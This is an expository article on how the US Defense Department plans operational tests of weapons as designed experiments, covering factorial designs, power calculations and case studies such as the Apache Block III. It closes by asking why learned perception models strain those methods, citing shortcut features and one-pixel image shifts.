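# Design of experiments in operational testing and its limits for high-dimensional learned systems

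## What is operational testing, and why did it adopt designed experiments?

Operational testing is the stage of weapons development in which ordinary military users operate a new system under conditions close to combat, so that officials can judge whether it works for its mission. In the United States, it usually comes just before the decision to begin full-rate production. Since 2010, the Pentagon office that oversees these tests has pressed the armed services to plan them as designed experiments. Planners choose a few conditions likely to affect performance, vary them systematically, and fit a statistical model to the results. The model estimates performance across those conditions, with a stated uncertainty.

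Statisticians developed the design of experiments on farms and in factories. The method carries over fairly well to a missile or a radar, where a handful of conditions usually accounts for most of the variation in performance. It is much less obvious that it carries over to systems that learned their behavior from data and whose input may be an image of millions of numbers.

### What an operational test decides, and who runs it

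The verdict has two main parts. A system is operationally effective if a unit equipped with it can accomplish its mission, and operationally suitable if the unit can keep it working in the field, which depends largely on reliability and maintenance. Both are judgments about people using equipment. "Individual systems do not have missions," wrote Catherine Warner, then science advisor to the Pentagon's test director, in *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (Warner, 2013), a review of how far statistical methods had spread through military testing. She described a ground combat vehicle whose key requirements were seats for nine, a fit inside a C-130 transport plane and a particular radio, all of which a passenger van could have met. The key requirements for an amphibious ship covered helicopter spots, storage spaces and top speed, which a tester could check with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

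Developmental testing comes earlier and addresses engineering questions. Contractors and government engineers test components and prototypes, often against technical specifications, while the design can still change. An operational test requires the production version of a system or something very close to it, trained users like those who will eventually operate it, and a realistic enemy. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.98 (DoD, 2024), which sets the rules for such tests, allows the contractor's employees to take part only in the roles they would have once the system is deployed.

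Each service has its own operational test agency. By Warner's count, the agencies ranged in 2012 from 84 people in the Marine Corps to 934 in the Army, and the Navy's 297 people managed 244 programs. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or test director, sits above the agencies. (DOT&E refers to both the official and the office.) The director must approve the test plan before operational testing can start on any program on the director's oversight list, which includes the major weapons, and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) identifies two audiences for the results. Acquisition executives need facts before full-rate production, and troops need to know what the weapon can and cannot do before they take it into combat.

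### Factors, levels and cells

The Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a laser-guided rocket that aircraft fire at ground targets, illustrates the basic terms of designed experiments. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) gives its requirement as a radial miss distance of less than 2 meters. Miss distance is the *response*, the outcome that testers measure. A *factor* is a condition that testers vary because they expect it to affect the response. The factors here include launch altitude and slant range, the straight-line distance from the aircraft to the target. A factor's *levels* are the values testers set it to, such as low and high altitude or short and long range. A *test cell* is one combination of levels, such as low altitude with long range. Two factors with two levels each make four cells, and adding day and night as a third factor makes eight.

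The *operational space* (military documents usually write "operational envelope") is the full range of conditions in which the weapon is meant to work, and it is always larger than the list of cells. A briefing by the Air Force's test center, AFOTEC (2009), gives the example of an aircraft dropping a bomb from anywhere between 5,000 and 25,000 feet against different types of threat. Because altitude is continuous, results at a few heights can give some information about the heights in between. Threat type is categorical, with no intermediate values between, for example, two kinds of missile battery.

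Planners usually begin with far more candidate factors than they can practically control. They vary some deliberately, hold others constant, and let the rest vary on their own while recording the values. They use judgment to decide how to treat each factor. The test office's training slides list three criteria: how strongly a factor is likely to affect the outcome, how often its levels will occur in operations, and how hard it is to control. Operators and engineers have to assess these before any statistical work begins.

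A *learned system* has components whose behavior comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Some of these components are perception models, which interpret sensor data. Given a camera frame, a radar return or a sonar recording, a perception model might output the label "truck" and a position. Other components are decision models, which choose or recommend actions based on a description of the situation, such as the position and fuel of their own aircraft, the tracks of other aircraft, the orders in force and sometimes the output of a perception model. The set of all inputs that a model could receive is its *input space*. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, any of which can affect a perception model's output, whereas the rocket test had two factors.

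### From the 1998 critique to the 2009 agreement

Statisticians had been telling the Pentagon to design its tests better for more than a decade before doing so became policy. The fullest statement of their case is the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), by a panel charged with examining the statistics of operational tests. The panel soon concluded that better formulas alone would not help much, because the process in which they were used was at fault. The services treated the operational test as one big event at the end of development, when design flaws were expensive to fix, and seldom combined its results with data from earlier tests. The panel called this use of operational tests "not coherent".

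For most complicated weapons, programs could not afford the sample sizes needed for significance tests at the usual confidence levels, and many people in acquisition had concluded that they could not afford "statistically valid" testing either. The panel's most useful argument was that this didn't follow, because besides setting the sample size, statistics can help a program choose the shots that would yield the most information for a fixed budget. A program that never considers this choice is either running more test cases than it needs or throwing away information from those it has run.

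The panel conceded to the sceptics that, with reasonable resources, standard statistical measures of confidence often cannot by themselves support the certification the law requires, that a complex system is effective and suitable. It wanted Congress to change the law so that the main purpose of operational testing would be learning rather than confirming. It also wanted a statement of uncertainty with every estimate of performance, and routine use of modern experimental design. For software-intensive systems, it instead recommended testing according to expected usage, because when time is short the failures found will probably be the frequent ones.

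Before 2010, Warner noted, testers had no guidance or requirement to use statistical techniques. The first joint step toward a rule came on 20 February 2009, when technical staff from the Army, Navy, Air Force and joint test agencies met with the test director's office and two specialists from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In slides from that year, the Army's test command, ATEC, made fun of the jargon ("Risk-free Alpha and Beta bonds") and recorded a disagreement over what makes an experiment rigorous. Some people wanted more realistic scenarios and enemies free to adapt.

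The meeting nevertheless produced a common position, which the test director and the heads of the test agencies endorsed in DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation*. They agreed to consider the method seriously for every test program, to start early with a team that knows the operational conditions, and to use the results of early tests to plan later ones. They also acknowledged that designed experiments would not necessarily reduce the resources an adequate test requires, and that each agency would need people with professional training in the subject.

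### What the test director asked for in 2010

Endorsing a method left open what a test plan had to contain. J. Michael Gilmore, who had become test director in 2009, settled that in DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010), a two-page memorandum of 19 October to the test agencies. Since tests of major systems cannot proceed without the director's approval, his list of what he looked for in a plan had real force:

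- the goal of the experiment, which should reflect whether a unit can carry out its whole mission in a realistic environment;
- quantitative response variables tied to that mission, which need not be the ones in the requirements document;
- the factors that affect those responses, with a plan that covers their levels broadly and concentrates on the factors of most interest;
- a method for varying the factors across both developmental and operational testing;
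- the statistical power and confidence of the test, wherever these make sense for the response.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Confidence here means the probability that the test reports no effect when none exists. Gilmore wanted both figures because they quantify how much testing is enough, so officials can weigh the cost of more runs against the risk of a wrong conclusion. He refused to supply a template. Operators and engineers were to provide the factors and levels at the outset, and he expected each program to make its own tradeoffs.

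### One threshold or the whole operational space

By 2013 every agency had adopted designed experiments to some degree, but Gilmore thought the Navy's was misapplying them. DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), which he sent to that agency on 26 June, criticized most Navy plans for still aiming only to verify the threshold in the requirements document. They sized the test solely by calculating the number of runs needed to show that average performance beat a single number.

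Gilmore objected that the average is usually meaningless. If a system always fails in one set of conditions and always succeeds in another, its average is 50 percent, which describes neither. In an example from the test office's training slides, a follow-on test of mine detection by *Virginia*-class submarines seemed to show that performance had dropped since the initial test. The apparent drop came from a different mixture of mines in the second minefield. When DOT&E separated the results by type of mine, the performance of the sonar array in the submarine's chin had not changed significantly.

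Gilmore wanted *characterization*, an estimate of how performance changes across the operational space, so that crews know where a weapon performs well and where it doesn't. Checking the requirement remained a secondary goal. A month later he wrote to all the agencies. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) states that a test that characterizes performance precisely enough also shows whether the system meets its requirement, and under which conditions. Gilmore allowed exceptions for tests in which nobody can vary the factors, and for equipment such as body armor, where the threshold is a true minimum.

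The change of goal affects which runs a test includes. The draft plan for the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, which defends ships against incoming missiles, concentrated on single targets because the requirement did, although the Navy also uses the missile against raids of two or more. The plan for LHA-6, an amphibious assault ship, called for recording the threat's angle of arrival instead of controlling it, although the ship's guns are not symmetrical and the testers were already steering the targets by remote control. In the guided rocket test, testers flew all the low-altitude runs at short slant range and all the high-altitude runs at long range, so only two of the four combinations of altitude and range had any data. Performance differed between the two, but no analysis could separate the effect of altitude from that of range, a problem statisticians call confounding. A power calculation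 for the overall average would not have caught this, because it depends on the number of runs and not on where they lie in the operational space.

The resistance was mostly about cost. In its manual, the Navy agency advised testers to cut factors, warning that extra conditions could "exponentially grow the size of the test". DOT&E replied that this is true of designs that run every combination, but that other designs spread a modest number of runs across many conditions. Dropping a condition may not save much, because runs in one condition also help to estimate the scatter of results in the others. Another complaint was that nobody can calculate statistical power without knowing that scatter in advance. DOT&E answered that testers can estimate it from older systems, simulation and engineering judgment, and correct the estimate as testing proceeds.

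Both replies seem right for the weapons Gilmore had in mind. But the reply about cost depends on a statistical model that uses runs in one condition to help estimate performance in another, and he warned that designed experiments offer no "magical" way to predict performance in regions that nobody has tested. He also thought poorly of combinatorial test designs for this purpose. These designs aim to include every pair or triple of settings at least once. They suit software that fails the same way each time, but they have too little power to detect differences in performance when outcomes vary from run to run.

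How much the method saves depends on the case. In Warner's account of the tests of a chemical agent detector, Army evaluators at first distrusted both the statistical model and a continuous response. They repeated each set of conditions 16 times, for more than 10,000 data points. Later tests measured the time until detection instead of a yes or no, used 6 repetitions, and needed fewer than 1,000 points. For the SPY-1D naval radar, a retrospective study found that a designed test would have cut the runs by a factor of ten. But redesigning the test for the P-8A patrol aircraft showed that the plan needed more torpedo events, which testers could borrow from the torpedo's own program. Most of these figures come from the office that was promoting the method or from its advisers, and several compare a real test with a hypothetical one. The detector is therefore better evidence than the radar, although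 part of its saving came from changing the response and not from the placement of the runs.

Part of the trouble may have been a lack of statisticians. In 2012 the Navy's test agency had no civilian employee with a degree in mathematics or statistics, while the Army's had 53.

### What a designed test found about the Apache

The operational test of the Apache Block III attack helicopter, now the AH-64E, shows the approach at work in a mock battle, where control is hard to come by. In March and April 2012, at the National Training Center in California, five new helicopters and five of the older Block II flew 28 missions against a dedicated opposing force. The plan, as DOT&E described it, varied four factors at two levels each:

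| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Aircraft type | Block III, Block II |
| Mission type | reconnaissance, attack |
| Drone support | with, without |
| Light | day, night |

That makes 16 cells for 28 missions, which left little room for repetition. The planners had guessed that about 30 missions would fit into one training rotation. They chose a mission score as the response because a win-or-lose result would have required many more missions.

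The new Apache can receive video from a drone, and its crew can also control the drone's sensor and flight path. The test treated drone support as a separate factor so that the analysts could examine how much of the difference between the new and old helicopters was due to the drone. They could not have done this if the new Apache had always flown with drone support. DOT&E found that when live drone video gave the new helicopters usable intelligence, they acquired targets at longer range, fired from farther away and succeeded more often than the old ones. But crews had some difficulty gaining and keeping control of the drone's sensor, and the case study that Warner summarized concluded that expecting Apache pilots to control a drone can hinder the mission. DOT&E told the Army to find out why the datalink dropped out and to keep refining its tactics for working with drones.

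The data were very noisy, so the evidence about the drone is only suggestive. One of the test's most alarming findings was unrelated to its four factors. The radar warning receiver gave so many false alarms that pilots ignored or switched off all their countermeasure warnings. Learning this took real pilots in a realistic fight, but not a designed experiment. The need for such realism is the older argument for operational testing, and it is still a good one.

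### Whether the approach has lasted

Test plans improved, but Warner listed two weaknesses that still limited the conclusions in 2013. Conditions in the field sometimes differed from those in the plan, and analysts often reported only one overall mean from a carefully designed test.

Such a mean can hide very poor performance in one combination of conditions. Lillard and Freeman, who both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports the test office, gave an example in *Taking the Next Step*. The system, which they did not name, had to keep a moving target in track. It was tested in 168 trials, by day and night, with large and small targets, fast and slow. Averages for each level of each factor suggested a success rate above 75 percent under all conditions. But a statistical model that allowed the factors to interact showed that the system tracked large, fast targets very poorly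 at night.

DOT&E continued to use designed experiments for its largest programs. By 2016 it was citing the example of the F-35 fighter, whose test planners used them to cover each mission area and to compare the aircraft with the older A-10 in close air support.

DoD Instruction 5000.98, in effect since 9 December 2024, keeps design of experiments but prescribes it less firmly. It requires testers to use "the latest advances in science" and lists design of experiments as one example, alongside statistical inference and big data analytics. Testers must still aim to cover the relevant operational conditions and justify the size of the test. The instruction also sets strict rules for execution, the subject of Warner's complaint. Testers may not depart from an approved plan without consultation, the test director must agree to changes for systems on the oversight list, and a test with lost data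 counts as incomplete unless the director waives the requirement. The larger change is in when plans are updated. Gilmore's memoranda already encouraged testers to learn from one phase to the next, but the instruction calls for updating plans continually over a program's life, using Bayesian and similar methods that combine earlier evidence with new results. For systems that contain AI, it refers testers to a separate manual.

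## How does a designed experiment characterize a weapon with a few dozen runs?

A designed experiment saves runs by using each of them in several comparisons. Suppose testers want to know how altitude, slant range and darkness affect the miss distance of the guided rocket. In a factorial design, as Telford explains in *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments*, they vary the factors together, so the same runs show the effect of each factor and the combined effects of two or more. If they instead changed one condition at a time from a baseline, testers would learn nothing about range from the night shots, and they couldn't tell whether long range matters more at night than by day.

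### Full and fractional factorials

A *full factorial* design includes every test cell, here all eight. In the table below, −1 stands for the low level of a factor (day, for light) and +1 for the high level (night, for light). The last column is the product of the range and light columns.

| Run | Altitude | Range | Light | Range × light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
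| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Analysts estimate the *main effect* of altitude by averaging the four high-altitude runs and subtracting the average of the four low-altitude runs. Long range and darkness appear equally often in both groups, so their own effects cancel. Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Analysts estimate the interaction of range and light the same way, using the product column. The eight runs give an overall average, three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction.

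The number of cells doubles with every added two-level factor, to 32 for five factors and 128 for seven, so the number of runs per cell matters. For the SPY-1D radar's low-altitude detection requirements, the original method called for 30 runs in each of 96 combinations, or 2,880 runs, which would have taken 96 hours. The Air Force Institute of Technology's version of the case, *Radar Detection Performance Using Design of Experiments*, records that the testers completed 670 runs. The smallest redesign fixed the target's speed, set five other factors at two levels each, and ran each of the 32 cells once.

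When a full factorial is too large, testers can use a *fractional factorial*, a balanced subset of the cells. Runs 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the table form a half fraction, in which each factor still appears twice at each level. But in those runs the altitude column is identical to the product column. If the high-altitude rockets miss by more, analysts can't tell whether the cause is altitude or the interaction of range and light. Statisticians call these two effects *aliased*.

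A design's *resolution* describes how serious the aliasing is. At resolution III, analysts may be unable to distinguish main effects from two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, they can estimate every main effect separately but may confuse some two-factor interactions with one another. At resolution V, they can separate all the main effects and two-factor interactions from one another but may still confuse them with interactions of three or more factors. With five factors, a half fraction of 16 runs achieves resolution V. Air Force testers planned a five-factor half fraction to see how well an F-15's targeting pod tracked moving vehicles. The plan had 19 runs, including a few at intermediate settings. Its power was about 30 percent for an effect of one standard deviation and 80 percent for an effect of two, so it could reliably detect only large effects.

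The principle of *sparsity of effects* justifies leaving out cells. DOT&E summarizes it as the observation that a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems. The radar results partly support this. The model fitted to 32 runs kept only three main effects (the target's radar cross-section, its altitude, and jamming) and one interaction, and accounted for 95 percent of the variation in detection range. Sea state had no significant effect, which made the analyst suspect the simulator that supplied the sea clutter. The large effects in a small experiment deserve more trust than the fine detail of its model. In a 192-run version of the design, the same three main effects stood out, but a different interaction appeared and the share of variation explained fell to 79 percent.

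### Curves and awkward combinations

Two levels of a factor can only define a straight line. If a seeker works best at medium altitude and badly at both extremes, a two-level design may show no effect of altitude. *Response-surface* designs add intermediate levels. A common type is the *central composite* design, which Sandia National Laboratories describes as a full or fractional factorial with added center points and "star points" for estimating curvature. A center point sets every continuous factor to its middle value, and a star point moves only one of them away from the middle.

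NIST, the US standards institute, gives typical response-surface sizes of 13 runs for two factors, 20 for three, 31 for four and 32 for five. The fifth factor adds only one run because the five-factor design uses half of the possible factorial combinations. These designs let analysts estimate main effects, two-factor interactions and a quadratic term for each continuous factor. A quadratic curve has only one bend, so analysts could still miss a narrow dip in performance between two tested levels. Categorical factors have no intermediate levels. Testers checking the F-15's display of where its missiles could reach therefore had to repeat a three-factor central composite design for each combination of missile version and radar mode, for a total of 64 runs.

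Operational spaces often contain combinations that nobody can test. In one test of an aircraft jammer, the old jammer worked on only one of the two aircraft variants, and one variant could fly only some of the maneuvers. *Optimal* designs handle such cases. The planner specifies a statistical model, the number of runs and the impossible combinations, and a computer searches for the set of runs that scores best on a chosen criterion. A D-optimal design makes the estimated effects as precise as possible as a group. An I-optimal design minimizes the average variance of the model's predictions across the operational space, and a G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction error.

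The Mobile Gun System, an armored vehicle with a tank-like cannon, shows how much the choice of test conditions can affect statistical power. Three mission types, four kinds of terrain, three threat levels, and day or night give 72 possible combinations. After an early deployment disrupted the test plan, the Army completed 16 missions. According to DOT&E's case study, the power to detect the effects of the four factors ranged from 0 to 53 percent for those missions, and would have ranged from 37 to 72 percent for 16 missions in a D-optimal design. Both ranges are low, but an optimal design with 36 missions would have reached 65 to 93 percent.

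An optimal design is optimal only for the model the planner specified. If that model omits an interaction, the design may not include the runs needed to detect it.

Classical designs are now common in planning live defense tests, as Medlin, Avery and Miller (2021) note in *Test Design Challenges in Defense Testing*, while simulation studies often use space-filling designs, which spread their points through the whole operational space. For five factors, the classical options compare as follows:

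| Design | Runs | What analysts can separate | What they can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial, two levels | 32 | All main effects and interactions | Curvature |
| Half fraction | 16 | Main effects and two-factor interactions | Curvature, higher-order interactions |
| Quarter fraction | 8 | Main effects, if interactions are negligible | Curvature, most interactions |
| Central composite | 32 | Main effects, two-factor interactions, simple curvature | Higher-order interactions, sharp local changes |
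| Optimal | Planner's choice, at least one per model term | Terms in the planner's model | Terms left out of the model |

### The regression model

With each two-level factor coded as −1 or +1, the usual model for the response *y* is

y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ε

Here β₀ is the overall average, βᵢ is half the change in the response when factor *i* goes from low to high, and βᵢⱼ is the interaction of factors *i* and *j*. The last term, ε, is random scatter with an average of zero and the same standard deviation σ in every cell. Four factors require 11 coefficients: the average, four main effects and six two-factor interactions.

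A tutorial from DOT&E applies the model to 12 runs, three in each of four cells. The response is detection range, and the cell averages are:

| | Slow target | Fast target |
|---|---|---|
| With countermeasures | 1.37 | 3.20 |
| Without countermeasures | 6.27 | 4.00 |

If x₁ is +1 for a fast target and x₂ is +1 when the target uses countermeasures, the fitted model is

range = 3.71 − 0.11x₁ − 1.43x₂ + 1.03x₁x₂

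When countermeasures are used, fast targets are easier to detect than slow ones, but without countermeasures they are harder to detect. These differences nearly cancel, so the main effect of speed is small. An analyst who left out the interaction between speed and countermeasures would tell crews that speed is unimportant, which would be wrong in both situations.

If the scatter is about the same in all four cells of the 12-run test, testers can pool the data to estimate it, which shortens the confidence intervals by 25 to 50 percent. Each cell's average still depends on its own three runs. If analysts can also drop the interaction from the model, data from all four cells help to estimate each average. A fractional design always relies on other cells' data in this way, because some of its cells have no runs.

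For a shot that simply hits or misses, a linear model could predict a hit probability above 1. Analysts use *logistic regression* instead, which applies the same terms to the logarithm of the odds of a hit, where *p* is the hit probability:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Analysts fitted a model of this type to 392 test results for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, with propellant charge and temperature as factors. The success rate was 83 percent at ambient temperature, 78 percent in heat and 64 percent in cold. The 19-point difference between ambient and cold was statistically significant, but the 5-point difference between ambient and hot was not, even with that much data. The firings did not come from a designed experiment, so the analysts warned against treating the correlations as causes.

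### How many runs are enough?

Consider four factors at two levels each, with two runs in each of the 16 cells, for 32 runs. Suppose that miss distance under fixed conditions has a standard deviation of 10 m, and that testers want to detect any factor that changes the average by 10 m. For every factor, 16 runs are at the low level and 16 at the high level. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

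10 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 3.5 m

At 95 percent confidence, analysts report an effect if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 6.9 m. A true effect of 10 m is 2.83 standard errors from zero. By the normal approximation, the power, or the chance that the estimate passes the cutoff, is Φ(2.83 − 1.96) ≈ 0.81, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The exact power is slightly lower because analysts must also estimate the scatter from the data. For the radar's 32-run design, with the same ratio of effect to scatter, the power was 77.7 percent, and doubling the runs raised it to 97.6 percent. Testers who changed one factor at a time would need 80 runs for the same standard error, 16 at the baseline and 16 for each of the four changes.

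Interactions are harder to detect than this suggests. To test whether long range adds more to the miss distance at night than by day, analysts compare four averages of eight runs each, and the standard error doubles to about 7.1 m. The power to detect a 10 m difference between the effect of range at night and its effect by day is only about 0.29. Analysts can report equal power for main effects and interactions in a test plan because they usually define an interaction as half of that difference.

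Power also depends on the scatter. If the standard deviation is 20 m instead of 10 m, power for the main effects falls to 0.29 too. The original plan for the Apache test had the same 32-run form, and its planners calculated a power of 0.93 for effects of one standard deviation, at the more lenient 80 percent confidence that many Pentagon test plans use. The Army flew 28 missions and left two cells empty, which reduced the calculated power only slightly, to between 0.85 and 0.89. But the four factors together explained only 20 percent of the variation in mission scores, and the case study states that the estimate of effect relative to scatter "was not very good". For effects of half a standard deviation, the power was about 0.5.

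Hit-or-miss results need many more runs. When the hit probability is around 80 percent, a result scored as 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A change of 20 points, from 70 to 90 percent, is therefore only half a standard deviation. For 80 percent power at 95 percent confidence, the total number of runs is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / 0.2² ≈ 125

Measuring a time instead, as testers did with the chemical agent detector, reduces the number of runs needed, even if the event never happens in some of them. In a six-hour search, analysts can record a failure to detect the target as "more than six hours", fit a curve to the detection times, and use it to estimate the probability of detection within six hours. In DOT&E's calculation, detecting a 20-point difference took 98 runs with this method and 166 with yes-or-no scoring.

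These calculations all concern the effects of factors. A program that wants only to show that average miss distance beats a threshold by 10 m needs only eight runs for the same power of about 0.8, because the average of eight runs has a standard error of 3.5 m. That figure would not have revealed the gaps in the guided rocket test, which is why Gilmore preferred power calculated factor by factor in his July 2013 memorandum. If a plan never varies the range, the effect of range cannot be estimated, and the omission is obvious. The calculated power also drops if two factors tend to move together, because the standard errors of their effects grow. Gilmore's other reason, which DOT&E calls key to judging whether a test is adequate, was that factor-level power is directly related to how precisely the test will measure performance in different conditions.

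In a plan for testing a mine-hunting drone against 112 mines, the power to compare the overall detection rate with its threshold was 0.93. The power for the same comparison was 0.76 for seabed mines alone and 0.77 for moored mines alone, and the power to detect a difference in performance between the two groups was 0.56. Reporting only the overall figure would make the test seem much more informative than it was.

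Even factor-level power calculations take the list of factors as given. The memorandum says that the choice of responses, factors, levels and model remains "paramount", and no formula can check that choice.

### A precision-guided weapon on land and at sea

DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* gives a complete official example of a test plan for a precision-guided weapon whose infrared seeker corrects its aim near the target. In nearly all the runs, the weapon stays attached to the aircraft while the seeker tracks a target, and the response is the distance between the seeker's final aimpoint and the planned one. A few live shots measure the actual miss distance. Attacks on buildings and on moving ships differ so much that the planners designed a separate experiment for each.

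The plan for land targets varies four factors: terrain (desert, mountain, urban or littoral), the orientation of the target's face, its contrast with the background, and the sun's elevation. The last three have two levels each, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 cells. The aircraft makes three passes in every cell, for 96 runs. At 80 percent confidence, the plan has power above 95 percent for main effects of one standard deviation and above 85 percent for two-factor interactions. Thirty more runs, outside the factorial design, demonstrate performance against GPS jamming, infrared countermeasures and camouflage.

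The ship tests required more factors: the sun's elevation at five levels, four types of target by size and speed, four viewing angles, two ranges, and the presence or absence of each of two groups of defenses. A full factorial would have 640 cells. The planners used a D-optimal design with 80 runs and no deliberate repetition. Power to detect a change of two standard deviations is 99 percent for the two-level factors, 68 percent for target type and viewing angle, and 56 percent for the sun's elevation, whose five levels get only about 16 runs each. The planners accepted the lower figures because 60 earlier runs in developmental and integrated testing also vary those three factors. Spreading the runs across phases is sensible, provided the weapon doesn't change much between them.

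The land design is weaker than it looks because it confounds terrain with humidity. Every littoral and urban run takes place in high humidity, and every mountain and desert run in low humidity. The planners intended to record humidity without controlling it, but if the seeker does worse near the coast, no analysis of these runs can determine whether terrain or humidity is the cause.

The repeated passes are a bigger problem, because all 96 runs involve only 16 targets and any peculiarity of a hangar affects every pass against it. Extra passes are easy to add, since an aircraft can fly against three or four targets in one area during a flight. But in the worst case, where all the scatter comes from differences between targets, the sample size for judging orientation or contrast is 16, and the power to detect a one-standard-deviation effect is roughly 75 percent instead of more than 95 percent.

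The planners of the jammer test faced the same difficulty. They could change the jamming from run to run but could change the aircraft only between sorties, and they had eight sorties. They accounted for this openly with a *split-plot* design, which counts sorties for factors such as aircraft type and individual runs for factors such as jamming. The calculated power to detect a one-standard-deviation effect was 97.5 percent for jamming and 26 percent for aircraft type. Standard designs assume that testers can randomize the order of runs. Randomization matters because crews improve with practice. If they fire all the short-range shots first, analysts may mistake their growing skill for an effect of range. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* guidance for test plans asks programs to note any use of blocking or split-plots.

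### Five assumptions behind the savings

A few dozen runs can characterize a weapon only if certain things are true of the weapon and the test. Whether they are true of learned models is a separate question. The assumptions are:

1. **The important factors are few and known.** The model has a term only for what planners thought to vary or record. Everything else goes into the scatter or, worse, distorts the estimated effects.
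2. **The response changes smoothly between tested levels.** Analysts fill the gaps with a straight line or a simple curve, so they can't see an abrupt failure between two levels.
3. **High-order interactions are small.** Without this, a fractional design attributes the effect of some combination of three or more conditions to a single factor or pair.
4. **Uncontrolled variation acts as noise that randomization averages out.** Weather, crew skill and the quirks of individual targets must not line up with the factors.
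5. **Runs are independent.** The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs only if each run brings new information, which a third pass over the same hangar may not.

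## Which assumptions of a designed experiment does a learned system strain?

Engineers who plan a flight test usually know which conditions will matter, because aerodynamic theory carries over from one aircraft to the next. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that testers have no comparable theory of how a learned system makes decisions. Two systems can make the same decisions in every test while basing them on entirely different information.

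Their example is a self-driving car that trains in places where the edge of the road nearly always coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a curb. The car may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge, and tests in similar places will suggest that it detects the edge well. If so, it will drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise. A test plan that varied light, weather and road surface could have had high power to detect the effects of all three and still have left out whether the ground rises at the road's edge.

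A learned system strains the assumption that the important factors are few and known. In a conventional test, uncertainty comes mainly from imprecise measurement, imperfect execution and unrecorded factors. With a learned system, testers also can't be confident that the factors they varied are the ones that drive its behavior.

### Six factors and 65,536 pixels

A plan to test a camera system that finds vehicles might list six factors: time of day, weather, terrain, range, viewing angle and vehicle type. But even a small grayscale image, 256 by 256 pixels, has 65,536 values. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 157,000 digits.

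Adding factors doesn't close the gap. Six factors at four levels each make 4,096 cells, and ten make 1,048,576. Running each of those million cells once, at one run a minute around the clock, would take about two years. For systems with hundreds of inputs or more, *SMLP* (2024), which describes a software tool for analyzing such systems, recommends picking out the influential inputs first and designing the experiment around them. That can work when each input has a fixed meaning, as a voltage or a temperature does, but a single pixel has no fixed meaning because the truck may be anywhere in the frame.

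But the size of the input space settles less than it seems to. The infrared seeker in the precision-guided weapon test also works from a sensor's view of a whole scene, and its planners described performance against land targets with four factors. The useful question is how much of the variation in performance the factors account for. Let *Y* be 1 if the model fails on an input and 0 if it succeeds, and let *X* be the test cell. The law of total variance states that

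Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the failure rates across cells, which the factors explain. The second is the average variance within cells. Suppose four equally common cells have failure rates of 2, 4, 6 and 20 percent. The overall rate is 8 percent, so the total variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The variance of the four rates is 0.0050. The factors therefore explain about 7 percent of the variance, although the worst cell fails ten times as often as the best.

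The large remainder is not alarming in itself. A missile with the same four failure rates would give exactly the same split, because yes-or-no outcomes always leave a lot of variance within cells. What differs is the source of the remainder. If *S* stands for everything about the scene that the factors leave out, the law applies again inside the cells:

E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] = E[Var(E[*Y* | *X*, *S*] | *X*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *X*, *S*)]

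The last term is the random variation that would remain if testers could repeat a run exactly. It may be large for a missile, since no two rocket motors burn alike. It is zero for a trained model that always gives the same output for the same image, so all the variation within a cell comes from differences between inputs that the test plan doesn't describe.

Testers seldom see a model's repeatability directly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that they may be unable to reproduce the exact input a model received. When they try to repeat a run, the input is then slightly different, so even a perfectly repeatable model can look erratic.

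### Jumps between the tested points

Analysts who have results at 5,000 and 25,000 feet can predict performance at 15,000 feet only if performance changes gradually between those altitudes. If it changes by at most *L* for each unit of a factor, then a prediction copied from the nearest tested point, a distance *d* away, is wrong by at most *L* × *d*. Testers can lower this limit by spacing the points more closely. If performance can jump, no such *L* exists, and close spacing does not limit the error.

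Performance can also change abruptly in physical systems, as in the guidebook's example of flight near the speed of sound. Testers can use physics to predict where that happens and put extra runs there. For most learned models, they have no theory to predict where the jumps are, and poor results may be scattered through the operational space instead of lying at its edges.

The best-measured jumps in a network's output come from moving an image slightly. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted pictures by a single pixel, which no person would notice. The shift changed a network's top label up to 30 percent of the time when they shrank the picture and set it in a black frame, and about 5 to 14 percent of the time with ordinary cropping. They traced much of the problem to the way these networks discard points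 between layers. A feature that produces a strong signal when it falls on a retained point may produce almost none when it falls between retained points.

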